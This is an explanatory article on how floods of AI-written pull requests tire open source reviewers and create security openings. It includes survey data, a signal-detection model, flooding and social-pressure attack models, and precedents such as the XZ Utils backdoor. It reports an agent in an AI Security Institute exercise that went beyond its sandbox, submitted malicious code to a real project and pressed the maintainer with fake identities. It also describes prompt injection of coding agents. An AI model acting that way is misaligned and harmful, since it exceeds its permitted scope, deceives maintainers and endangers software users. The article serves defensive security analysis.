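# Reviewer fatigue as a security weakness when AI-written code floods human review

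## Code review and the surge of AI-written contributions

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Most software projects depend on this, especially open source projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and alter, because they take changes from strangers. Reviewer fatigue is the loss of care that sets in when reviewers have too much to read. For a long time it was mainly a worry about quality and morale. It became a security question once coding agents, AI systems that write code and can submit it with little or no human help, made changes quick and easy to produce while people went on reading them at roughly the old pace. If the volume of changes makes reviewers more likely to miss a harmful one, an attacker can deliberately flood them with changes, and a faulty AI system can do the same damage without anyone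 intending it.

### From submission to merge

Changes to a project's code usually arrive as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone submits for review before they are merged. Say a student notices that an open source library for reading image files crashes whenever a file has an empty title. The library's code and its whole history are stored in a repository on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. The student doesn't have permission to change that repository, so they copy it, fix the bug in the copy and open a pull request asking the project to take the fix. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes a GitHub pull request as a combination of the proposed code, its "diff" (a line-by-line comparison with the old version), a discussion and a merge button.

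Automated checks run before a person reviews the code. GitHub's Actions service can build the program with the change and run the project's tests, and the results appear beside the pull request. Tests catch changes that break something the developers thought to test for. They are little help against a flaw that nobody foresaw, and anyone hiding a deliberate flaw would check that the tests still pass.

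Then a person reads the diff. The reviewer can comment on single lines, ask why the student did it this way, or propose edits. The student revises, the tests run again, and the reviewer reads again. *Code Review in the Classroom* (2020) describes the two possible outcomes as the code being "patched or discarded". If the review goes well, a maintainer, meaning someone with the authority to accept or refuse changes to the project, merges the fix. It then goes out in the next release to every program that uses the library, and hardly any of the library's users will read it.

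In a company, the reviewer is normally a colleague. On a public open source project, almost anyone may comment, but usually only a few people have the write access needed to merge. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that volunteers maintain the vast majority of open source software. Earlier research summarised by Treude and Baltes found that maintainers trust changes based on the contributor's reputation. A stranger's first pull request needs the closest reading because the maintainer has no reputation to judge it by, and AI tools have done most to make this kind of contribution easy.

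Many pull requests skip parts of this path. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) draws on 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025, in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (a star is a user's bookmark and a rough sign of popularity). Only 24.2% received a formal review, and 39.7% drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's. These figures may miss some human reading, because three of the five agents submit through the account of the developer who launched them, and that developer may have read the code beforehand. Even so, a change that came in as a pull request may not have been read by a second person.

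### What review is for

Formal review began at IBM, where Fagan described code inspections in a 1976 paper. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists the stages as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, and puts the effort required at up to three percent of a project's total. Projects today use a lighter process. Bacchelli and Bird, whose 2013 study popularised the name "modern code review", defined it as informal, tool-based and regular.

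Catching defects is the reason people most readily give for code review. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists many others from earlier studies, including finding better solutions, spreading knowledge of the code, sharing ownership of it and recording why it looks the way it does. Open source projects also use review to build community, and many find their next maintainer by patiently reviewing a poor first attempt. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) reports community building among the motives in a comparison of Microsoft with open source projects.

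Reviewers seem to be better at these other jobs than at finding serious bugs. Bacchelli and Bird found that most review comments were style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent. Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. Both findings are cited here from *The End of Code Review*, which may stress them because it argues for dropping human inspection, though neither study set out to make that case. Review was already unreliable at catching subtle security flaws before coding agents existed, and a reviewer looking for a hidden flaw is generally doing several other things at the same time.

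### How much the volume has grown

*How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a 2026 GitHub post introducing a new control for maintainers, reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month across GitHub in January 2023. In 2026 they are merging over 90 million a month, roughly 3.6 times as many.

The figure covers all merged pull requests, so it measures neither AI authorship nor unsolicited contributions. An engineer's routine change to an employer's product counts the same as a stranger's contribution to a volunteer's project. The figure also leaves out pull requests that maintainers read and rejected, which account for much of the wasted effort. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that pull requests maintainers flag as "AI slop", meaning low-quality generated work, are rarely merged.

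GitHub's annual report on platform activity, *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October, is a better source on AI authorship. More than 40% of the pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). There were 110 million of these agent-drafted pull requests in September, about six times the March count. Developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in public and private repositories over the twelve months to 30 September. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, gives 402 million for the same period two years earlier. The monthly averages are about 108 million and 34 million, which is consistent with the "over 90 million" above, though GitHub may not have defined the two series in the same way.

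If September's 110 million agent pull requests were six times the March count, agents started about 18 million in March. At a 17% share, the total that month was about 108 million. The September total was at most 275 million, so pull requests with no detected agent also seem to have grown, from around 90 million to perhaps as many as 165 million. Some of those will be agents' work that GitHub could not recognise, since the company treats its detected share as a minimum. The timing of the growth is less clear. Treude and Baltes cite an earlier GitHub figure of more than 17 million agent pull requests a month in June 2026, which is no higher than the March count implied here. Either nearly all of the growth came over the summer or GitHub was counting something slightly different.

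Studies of repository samples also indicate that reviewers are getting more changes and, on average, bigger ones. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects and found them in between 22% and 29% as of February 2026, with most of the adoption occurring between March and October 2025. It also concludes that agents' contributions are larger than humans'. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java repositories and found that the median change with agent support was 93 lines of code, compared with 52 for changes by people alone. Most of these repositories are small and young, with a median of three stars, so the gap may not hold for the projects that much of the internet runs on. But GitHub's platform-wide data shows a similar difference. Rojas reports that 87% of agent-started pull requests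 touch more than one file, compared with 79% of the rest.

None of this measures contributions per reviewer on projects that accept work from outsiders, which is the number that matters most for fatigue. The closest measure in GitHub's public data counts pushes (uploads of code) and pull requests that developers in one economy send to public repositories in another. That count rose 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, according to GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update*, but it includes both regular project members and newcomers.

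### What maintainers report

In 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many large open source projects, surveyed contributors and maintainers about the load on their projects, with sponsorship from the software company Red Hat. Its *Survey on Generative AI and Open Source Software Development* was open to anyone who contributes to or maintains open source software, whether or not they use AI. The 234 respondents answered questions on whether contributions had grown, how many of the incoming ones were poor, how long reviews took, what worried them and what rules their projects had.

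The Linux Foundation released survey results on 20 October 2026 in *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*. In the survey, 59% of maintainers report a growing volume of contributions since generative AI arrived, and respondents estimate that 25% of incoming pull requests are low quality. On large projects, those with more than 50 contributors, the figures are 69% and 31%. Carter, who leads research at the foundation, reports in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that 64% of maintainers on large projects say AI-assisted contributions have made review cycles longer.

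Maintainers' main concern also varies with project size. On smaller projects it is still code quality, while on large ones it is burnout, at 63%, with quality at 60%. Zorz (2026) remarks in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that large projects don't seem to spread the extra work over more people, though one might have expected them to.

The survey's exact numbers are not very reliable. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat Funded a Report*, notes that the foundation recruited through its own newsletters and social channels and those of partners, including Red Hat, and that the 25% is an estimate by 111 respondents, not a count. The large-project figure of 31% must rest on fewer answers. A three-point gap between burnout and quality is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. People with a grievance about AI contributions may also have been more willing to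 spend twenty minutes on the form, although the reward, a discount on the foundation's training courses, would have drawn others. The survey is still useful for showing the direction of change, as most maintainers who answered see more contributions coming in, and the pressure looks worse on large projects, whose code tends to have the most users.

Many projects have no formal policy on AI use. Of the 119 people who answered the question, 35% said their project formally permits it and 10% said their project bans it. Another 23% plan to write a policy, and 32% have no policy and don't plan to write one. About a quarter of projects have no way of verifying AI-assisted contributions. In the other projects, Zorz writes, maintainers rely on trust in contributors they know or on reading the code themselves. Three in four maintainers also use AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarise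 a change or look for logic bugs.

### Cheap to write, slow to read

The standard explanation for the strain on reviewers is that code has become much easier to write but not to review. In the 1990s, a contributor to a mailing-list project had to subscribe, learn the local customs, format the patch correctly and argue for it. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, from February 2026, calls this friction a "natural, if imperfect filter". It kept some good people out, but those who got through had usually engaged with the project. Today an AI agent can generate a pull request in seconds.

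Reviewing code is harder to speed up than writing it because the reviewer has to work out what the change is meant to do, whether the project wants that, how it interacts with code that isn't in the diff, and what might go wrong later. An author who wrote the change by hand had already done much of this thinking and could answer questions about it, but someone who gave an agent a one-line instruction may not be able to. Polished code used to be weak evidence that the author had taken care, but it no longer is. Bad code that looks polished is about the most time-consuming kind to reject. Carter describes reviewers facing submissions that look clean at first glance but lack architectural context, coherence or proper testing.

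However, people who use AI told the Linux Foundation that it roughly halves the time they spend writing code and cuts their review time by more than 40%. By those figures, review is speeding up nearly as much as writing, so the review queue would hardly change if the same people did both jobs in the same proportions.

A hypothetical project has one maintainer, who has five hours a week for review and spends half an hour on each pull request, so can handle ten a week. AI tools that cut review time by 40% raise that to about sixteen. If the project's existing contributors double their output from eight pull requests a week to sixteen, the maintainer can just keep up. But AI also brings in people who could not have contributed before (71% of maintainers in the survey say it makes starting easier) and lets one person send changes to dozens of projects in an afternoon. At thirty pull requests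 a week, the maintainer reaches saturation, which means that contributions arrive faster than reviewers can examine them at their normal depth. The maintainer can then let the queue grow, refuse contributions unread, or read less carefully, and only the last of these lets more bad code through.

GitHub says in both of its posts that most of the people filling such queues mean well, and that they want to help a project, learn, be visible, or have something for a job application. In the survey, as Zorz reports, six in ten contributors say they read every line the AI wrote and run full tests before they open a pull request, though this is self-reported. About one in five never mention that they used AI. Even when everyone behaves decently, the contributor gets the credit for a merged change while the maintainer has to look after it for years.

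Maintainers had to filter out noisy reports long before language models. GitHub's February post describes the automated scanners that sent them waves of security and code-quality reports, and the triage systems that the Mozilla and GNOME projects built because most bug reports needed filtering. AI-written reports have since made the problem so much worse that the maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl closed its bug bounty.

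Treude and Baltes offer qualified support for treating review capacity as the main constraint. They examined 50 documents from 31 organisations and individuals, published between October 2025 and October 2026, about the pressure coding agents put on pull requests. The most common complaint, found in 35 documents, was that reviewers could not keep up. But 22 of the documents came from vendors, many of them selling a remedy. All nine documents by maintainers contained complaints about contribution norms, meaning unsettled expectations between projects and contributors, and seven contained complaints about unclear responsibility for a change. None contained complaints about volume or infrastructure as such. Maintainers may therefore be less concerned about the number of contributions than about the lack of anyone taking responsibility for them.

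### Hits, misses and false alarms

When most contributors mean well, few of the changes a reviewer reads are harmful. That makes it hard to judge how well review works, because a reviewer who approves everything will be right nearly all the time. Psychologists who study radar operators, baggage screeners and radiologists face the same difficulty. They use signal detection theory to separate an observer's skill from their readiness to object.

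In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a reviewer examines 100 changes, 10 of which are harmful, whether by design or by accident. The reviewer either objects to each change or accepts it.

| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | 8 (hits) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless change | 9 (false alarms) | 81 (correct acceptances) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

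A hit is a harmful change that the reviewer objects to, and a miss is one that the reviewer accepts. A false alarm is a harmless change that the reviewer objects to as harmful. The hit rate is 8 out of 10 harmful changes, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 9 out of 90 harmless changes, or 10%. Prevalence is the share of examined changes that are harmful, here 10%. The table leaves out changes that someone merges unread, though they can do as much damage as misses.

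Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell harmful items from harmless ones, whatever their readiness to raise an objection. The usual measure is *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. This reviewer's *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. A reviewer guessing at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a *d′* of zero. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the reviewer's suspicion follows a bell curve for harmful changes and another of equal width for harmless ones.

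The criterion is how much evidence an observer requires before calling an item harmful. If the same reviewer grows reluctant to delay people and objects only when nearly certain, hits might drop from 8 to 6 and false alarms from 9 to 3. *d′* would still be about 2.1, so the reviewer can tell good from bad as well as before but requires more evidence to object. If the reviewer instead gets tired and skims, hits might drop to 6 while false alarms stay at 9. *d′* would then fall to about 1.5, which means the reviewer has become worse at telling good from bad.

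Both reviewers miss four out of ten harmful changes, so a project that counted only misses could not tell them apart, even though they would need different remedies. A reviewer with a raised criterion might be helped by a reminder of what is at stake, or by support from colleagues when an objection turns out to be wrong. A reviewer who has lost sensitivity needs rest, fewer changes to review, or better tools.

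The share of harmful changes in the table is far too high for most real projects. If only one change in 1,000 were harmful, and the reviewer still caught 80% of harmful changes and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, 1,000 changes would produce about 100 false alarms and an 80% chance of catching the harmful one. That is about 125 mistaken objections for every correct one, most of them directed at people who were trying to help.

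## How an attacker could exploit overloaded reviewers

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to get into or influence it. In a software project, the obvious points are technical, such as the server that builds its releases or the passwords on its maintainers' accounts. A maintainer who reads strangers' pull requests is also part of the attack surface, because whatever the maintainer accepts becomes part of the program. Anyone with a free GitHub account can send that maintainer code, and can choose how much to send and when.

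Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, treat attention as a resource that an attacker can use up. They consider operators who monitor alerts in places like nuclear power plants. The attacker hides a real attack among many feints, which are fake attacks meant only to set off alerts. In their model, operators are more likely to judge an alert correctly when they spend longer on it, so feints that cut inspections short cause more mistakes. Huang and Zhu contrast this with attacks that exploit existing inattention, such as phishing emails. Both approaches apply to code review, since an attacker can either overload reviewers or target those who are already overloaded.

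### The argument in four premises

The claim that reviewer fatigue is a security weakness depends on four premises:

1. More changes arrive than reviewers can examine at their normal depth.
2. Overloaded reviewers catch a smaller share of the harmful changes they read.
3. An attacker can cheaply cause the overload, or wait for it.
4. Reviewers working at their normal depth would have stopped the attack.

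An attacker gains from fatigue only if all four conditions are true. The third doesn't matter if the harmful code comes from a faulty AI system.

Saturation is the best supported of these, at least on some projects. The evidence includes the survey answers about growing volume and longer review cycles, and an estimate in Axios from Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation. He says a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. At two to eight hours each, a hundred reports would take one maintainer at least five working weeks. But a project overloaded with bug reports can still have its pull requests under control. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) cites curl's author as saying that pull requests have not been a problem there, because nobody spends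 time on one until it has passed all 200 automated checks.

It is harder to show from open source projects themselves that overload lowers detection. There is reason to expect it, because reviewers who spread the same hours over more changes have fewer minutes for each. Research on hospital staff and security analysts who face constant false alarms also supports this expectation. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026*, which reports a talk by Robinson, warns that exhausted volunteers "might just accept malicious pull requests", but it gives no example of this happening. The study by Vanderose can't settle the question either, because it covers pull requests that maintainers had identified as AI slop and so leaves out any bad ones they missed.

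Overloading reviewers has certainly become easier. The security company Wiz, in *Six Accounts, One Actor*, counts more than 475 malicious pull requests that a single account opened within 26 hours in April 2026. In Huang and Zhu's *RADAMS* (2021), a fuller version of their model, the attacker sometimes faces a dilemma because the most destructive floods take more resources than the attacker can commit. AI makes feints easier to produce, but people still notice a flood. Waiting takes almost no effort and attracts no attention, and an attacker wouldn't need to do more on a project whose reviewers are already overloaded.

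The clearest evidence that ordinary review can stop an attack comes from an accident in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a hacking exercise on simulated networks and had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and opened a pull request containing malicious code on a real open source project. The agent then pressed the maintainer for approval using fake identities it had created. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the whole effort lasted 34 hours. A member of the public became suspicious, examined the code in an isolated environment and warned that it was malicious. The maintainer refused to merge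 it.

Neither account mentions a long queue at that project, so the incident mainly shows what people can catch when they have time to look. AISI considers the margin narrow in several of the cases it investigated, because the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Reviewers often miss subtle flaws even when they have plenty of time, which limits how much overload can matter. If a rested reviewer would catch only two out of ten well-hidden flaws, exhaustion can let through at most two more.

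### Four kinds of overload

The maintainer in the earlier hypothetical project could handle about sixteen pull requests a week with AI tools, but thirty were arriving. All thirty might come from well-meaning people. Neil (2026), a maintainer, suspects in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* that many contributors ask an AI model to list interesting projects, find problems in them and open pull requests, mostly to improve their GitHub profiles. This accidental overload can do harm if one of the thirty contains a serious mistake that the maintainer would normally have caught.

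An attacker might also notice that a project is busy and add one more pull request. Other people's contributions provide cover, so the attacker has to produce only one convincing change. Techzine describes how such an opening might arise under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to send security fixes back to the open source projects they rely on. If someone discovers a flaw in a popular component, thousands of manufacturers could send urgent fixes at the same time, and an attacker would need to get only one tampered fix accepted.

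An attacker could also flood a project deliberately, submitting many pull requests to hide a malicious one. Most of them could be harmless or even useful, as long as they take time to read. The attacker would need enough accounts that the maintainer couldn't easily block them all, and the attack would depend on the maintainer reading faster rather than closing the project to newcomers.

Slow social pressure doesn't require many contributions. The attacker, perhaps using several accounts, spends months or years being helpful, impatient or both. Eventually a tired maintainer approves something they shouldn't, or gives the attacker the authority to approve it. A cap on pull requests per account would hamper a flood, but it would do little to stop an opportunist who sends only one, and nothing to stop this kind of patient attacker.

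Burnout overlaps with all of these but is a different problem. It is a lasting exhaustion that can make a maintainer ill or drive them out of the project, and it matters whether or not any bad code gets in. A maintainer with burnout may well stop merging anything, which hurts the project's users but doesn't help an attacker get a malicious pull request accepted. A well-rested maintainer who comes back from holiday to two hundred pull requests, however, may skim them and miss malicious code.

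Maintainers often compare the volume of AI-written contributions to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so much traffic that it stops working. The comparison describes how the work feels well, but an attacker trying to get code merged needs the maintainer to keep merging. If the maintainer gives up and closes the project to outsiders, the attack has failed. The exception is an attacker who already knows of a flaw in the program and wants to delay the fix, since a flood could bury the pull request that contains it.

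### Who or what writes the harmful code

A harmful change may come from a person, as in most past attacks, or from a coding agent that works for an honest developer but has come under someone else's control. Agents read web pages, bug reports and other people's code as they work, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique known as prompt injection. AISI found that the agent in its exercise had tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. If a trusted contributor's agent followed such instructions, the harmful pull request would arrive under a name the maintainer knows, and the maintainer would probably read it less closely than one from a stranger.

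Or the author may be a model pursuing a goal in a way nobody authorised. AISI had asked its agents to solve a security puzzle inside a simulated network. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the puzzle appear unsolvable within the rules, though AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour. None of the instructions told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI cautions that it saw only a small number of events under unusual conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere.

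The reviewer sees a diff in each case and may be unable to tell which kind of author produced it. The difference matters more for the precautions a project can take beforehand, because a contributor's record is useful evidence about that person's intentions but much weaker evidence about an agent that recently took instructions from a web page.

### Earlier attacks on people's attention

Security staff have known about deliberate floods for more than twenty years. An intrusion detection system watches network traffic and raises an alert when something matches a known pattern of attack. An attacker who knows the patterns can send harmless traffic that matches them and triggers false alerts. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) called this "squealing" and described their paper as the first academic treatment of it. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) recount in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection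 Systems* that the FBI warned in March 2001 about Stick, an unreleased tool that automated such floods. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) write in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator* that these "alert storms" are meant to desensitise administrators and hide attacks.

Tedesco and Aickelin replayed a flood recorded at a hacking contest and got 300,741 alerts. They then limited each type of alert to two a second, with an allowance for short bursts, and replaced the surplus with a count, which left 696 alerts. The method worked because so many of the alerts were alike, so it can't condense thirty pull requests that each change something different.

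These papers make it plausible that an attacker can deliberately flood a human observer, but they provide little evidence about how the observer then performs. Mutz and colleagues tested detection software, Tedesco and Aickelin measured alert counts and running times, and Huang and Zhu simulated their operators. Alert monitoring is also easier to exploit than code review, because an attack continues if nobody reads the alert, whereas an unread pull request normally doesn't get merged.

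In September 2022, an attacker who had probably bought an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in with it, and each attempt sent the contractor a request for approval. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), these requests initially blocked the attacker, but the contractor eventually accepted one. Dark Reading adds that the attacker had also contacted the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as tech support, and told them to accept the prompt. This lie contributed to the approval, and annoyance at the repeated requests may have too.

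Every prompt the Uber attacker sent was a real attack rather than cover for one, and the contractor had to make only one mistake. The equivalent in code review would be to submit the same bad change repeatedly until somebody approved it. A maintainer who has rejected the change once can make this harder by recognising it the next time and blocking the account.

The backdoor in XZ Utils, discovered in 2024, is the closest precedent in open source. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained it largely alone for years. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following year several other accounts, which many investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained on the project's mailing list about the slow pace and urged Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that this was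 an unpaid hobby project and mentioned long-term mental health problems.

Jia Tan gradually became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, that account published two releases containing a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker access to a very large number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in late March after noticing that logins on a test system took about half a second longer than usual. By then the releases had reached some test versions of Linux but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

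Collin was overstretched, and the attacker seems to have exploited that without flooding him with contributions. A few emails and a couple of years of competent help were enough. Techzine reports that Robinson's team has since seen something similar on other projects, with fake accounts endorsing bad patches in the comments. AI also makes this kind of campaign easier, because one person can now run several believable fake contributors at once.

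### The nearest cases to a deliberate flood

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of anyone using an AI-driven flood of pull requests to hide a harmful one. A few incidents are similar in some respects.

The 475 pull requests Wiz counted were part of a campaign from March to April 2026, in which one attacker opened well over 500 across six accounts. Wiz concludes from their speed, and from how the code adapted to each project, that AI probably helped write them. But the attacker targeted automated systems that run a contributor's code as soon as a pull request arrives, before anyone has read it. The pull requests were spread over hundreds of projects, so they served to find weak targets rather than to wear down any one maintainer. Fewer than 10% of the attempts Wiz analysed succeeded, mostly against small hobby projects. Several well-known projects blocked the attack, in part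 by requiring a maintainer's approval before their automated systems would run a newcomer's code.

Another campaign, in April 2026, is more relevant to human reviewers. *Anatomy of a GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack Targeting MCP Repos*, one developer's account on wshoffner.dev, alleges that a single organisation was behind more than 200 nearly identical pull requests, each adding an automated job that would send proof of the project's identity to an outside server. By the developer's count, the campaign reached about 130 real projects, and 13 of them merged at least one of the pull requests. The account doesn't include the organisation's side, and the purpose may have been promotion. If the count is right, maintainers of about one project in ten accepted something that the developer considered suspicious when read properly. The account doesn't show whether those maintainers were busier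 than the rest, so it doesn't establish that overload was the cause.

A flood of uploads hit RubyGems, the registry from which Ruby programmers download packages of shared code, in May 2026, and the registry stopped accepting new users for four days. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, count over 2,000 packages uploaded on 11 and 12 May. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, by the security company Mend, puts the number in the tens of thousands and suggests that the many empty packages were either preparation for later use or "noise to overwhelm review". According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, the target seemed to be the registry itself and not its users.

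Mend's suggestion is the closest thing to a report of AI-generated cover, but the company was guessing while the response was still under way. Kitts and colleagues later attributed the flood to OpenAI's own internal agents, partly because hundreds of package names contained "oai", but they say they don't know why the agents acted as they did. Many of the packages fetched public information from UK local government websites. Adlam reports in *RubyGems May Attack* that RubyGems cannot confirm the attribution from its own evidence and found no sign that attempts to obtain other users' keys had succeeded. The registry also makes packages available without a maintainer approving each one first, so the uploads did not have to pass the kind of review that protects a project's code.

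In the RubyGems incident, defenders noticed the flood within a day and blocked it, which is how defenders tend to react. That reaction would not help an attacker who wanted a tired maintainer to approve one particular change, which is a reason to think that opportunism is a more realistic threat than deliberate flooding. Opportunists can rely on the overload that well-meaning contributors already cause, without doing anything conspicuous.

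### Attackers who get in without a flood

The main objection to this argument is that serious attackers have better options than exploiting overloaded reviewers. Chiang argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that most software supply chain attacks, which reach users through code their programs depend on, come through people or accounts that a project already trusts. Limits on outside contributions reduce the volume of poor submissions but don't address the problem of trust. Chiang worries that projects will mistake such limits for a security measure.

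More careful reading of strangers' pull requests would have done very little against several recent attacks. In September 2025, the Shai-Hulud worm began spreading through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages, which then infected more developers. The malicious releases came from legitimate accounts, so no outside contribution had to pass review. A related campaign in May 2026, Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised 172 packages across 403 versions, according to *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. In July 2026, an attacker tampered with four packages from the AsyncAPI project that together had more than three million downloads a week. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) concludes that the attacker had obtained the credentials of the automated account that publishes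 the project's releases.

An attacker who goes through review may not need the reviewers to be overloaded. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, used false identities to send a few patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They designed the patches to look like small bug fixes while introducing security flaws, and called them "hypocrite commits". They argued in their paper that such patches could get past reviewers, and said they had made sure that none of the flawed ones ended up in the kernel. Many kernel developers were angry that the researchers had experimented on them without consent. Wu and Lu withdrew the paper in 2021, so it was never formally published.

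How well the reviewers did is still disputed. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later reviewed the patches and concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored all the invalid ones. The study is therefore weak evidence that hidden flaws easily get through. But the researchers relied on small, plausible changes whose danger was hard to see, not on volume, and a maintainer might miss such danger even with plenty of time.

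These cases are strong evidence against overloaded review being the main way attackers get into open source software. Stealing credentials is more direct, and it lets the attacker publish a release that users will install without question. If a project has one week to spend on security, protecting its maintainers' accounts and release process probably comes before shortening the review queue.

The objection fits the xz case less well than it fits Shai-Hulud. Jia Tan had a trusted account by the time the backdoor went in, but earned that trust partly because the maintainer, Collin, was short of time and had nobody to share the work with. Chiang, who makes the objection, also thinks the real needs of open source projects are more review capacity and better control over permissions. More reviewers on XZ Utils might have made Collin less dependent on one helper and given someone else a reason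 to read that helper's work.

Publicly known attacks may also be a skewed sample. A worm that spreads through hundreds of packages soon attracts attention, and stolen credentials often leave traces in a log. But if a tired reviewer approved a flaw that an attacker had disguised as a mistake, whoever eventually found it would probably fix it as an ordinary bug and have little reason to check whether the reviewer had been overloaded.

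## How volume lowers the chance of catching bad code

Publicly known attacks provide little evidence of how much protection a project loses when its reviewers have too much to read. A simple model can give a rough idea of how large the loss might be, though its numbers are invented for illustration.

One reviewer has 600 minutes a week for reading changes, divides the time equally among them, and merges every change they don't object to. One of the week's changes is harmful. If the reviewer reads it for *t* minutes, the chance of noticing the problem is

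*P*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/20)

where exp is the exponential function. Twenty minutes of reading gives a 63% chance of noticing, forty minutes gives 86% and an hour gives 95%, so each extra minute helps less than the one before.

If 20 changes arrive in a week, the reviewer can spend 30 minutes on each and will miss the harmful one 22% of the time. If 100 arrive, each gets six minutes and the miss rate rises to 74%. This increase comes entirely from the shorter reading time, because the model doesn't assume that the reviewer gets tired or careless.

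The reviewer could also respond to the 100 changes by picking 20 at random, reading those for 30 minutes each, and leaving the other 80 unmerged. The harmful change would be merged that week only if it were among the 20 (a 20% chance) and the reviewer missed it (a 22% chance). The chance of both is about 4.5%.

| | 20 arrive, reads all | 100 arrive, skims all | 100 arrive, reads 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
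| Minutes per change read | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Chance of finding the harmful change that week | 78% | 26% | 16% |
| Chance of merging it that week | 22% | 74% | 4.5% |
| Changes left waiting | 0 | 0 | 80 |

A reviewer who carefully reads only 20 of the week's 100 changes is less likely to find the harmful one than a reviewer who skims all 100. Reading fewer is safer only because the unread changes aren't merged. If the reviewer merged the other 80 unread, the harmful change would get in 84% of the time, which is worse than skimming everything.

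The 4.5% also applies only to the first week. If the reviewer eventually gets to all 100 changes and reads each for 30 minutes, the harmful one ends up in the program 22% of the time, the same as when only 20 arrived. The figure stays below 22% only if the project permanently closes some changes unread.

Overload makes a project less secure when reviewers skim or merge under pressure, and causes delay when they let the queue grow. It isn't well established which response is more common. Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024), in *Towards debiasing code review support*, designed review tools around both possibilities. In one of their scenarios, a reviewer under time pressure looks for a quick approval, and in another, a reviewer with too many requests puts them off. The behavior in these scenarios was assumed from psychology. Eight people tried the tools, but they tested usability, not how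 many flaws the tools helped to catch.

### What a growing queue costs

When more changes arrive than reviewers can read, the queue grows each week by the difference. With 100 arrivals and 20 reviews a week, 800 changes are waiting after ten weeks, which is 40 weeks of reading. A smaller excess takes longer to cause problems but doesn't clear by itself. With 22 arrivals a week, about 100 changes would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait about five weeks for review. In practice, queues don't grow forever, because some contributors give up and maintainers close old pull requests.

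Some of the waiting changes may be security fixes. If 100 new changes arrive each week and the reviewer picks 20 at random from the whole queue, a fix submitted in the first week has a 62% chance of still being unread after four weeks. Anyone who knows about the flaw can exploit it in the meantime. A maintainer who recognises a security fix can read it first, but some look like ordinary bug fixes, and the contributor may not know that the bug is dangerous.

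Waits like these would be far longer than normal for large projects. *Code Review as Decision-Making* cites a median of under 24 hours from submission to acceptance across eight large open source projects, and under four hours at Google. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found that reviews finish sooner when the queue is short and the change is small. It also cites a study in which it was hard to find a suitable reviewer for 4% to 30% of reviews, and these took 12 days longer on average.

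Reviewers can also start skimming when the queue is long, because contributors complain and employers want their features released. Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, warned in 1976 that immediate work pressure tends to make inspections a low priority unless managers schedule time for them. A volunteer project usually has nobody to do that scheduling.

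### Where the formula comes from

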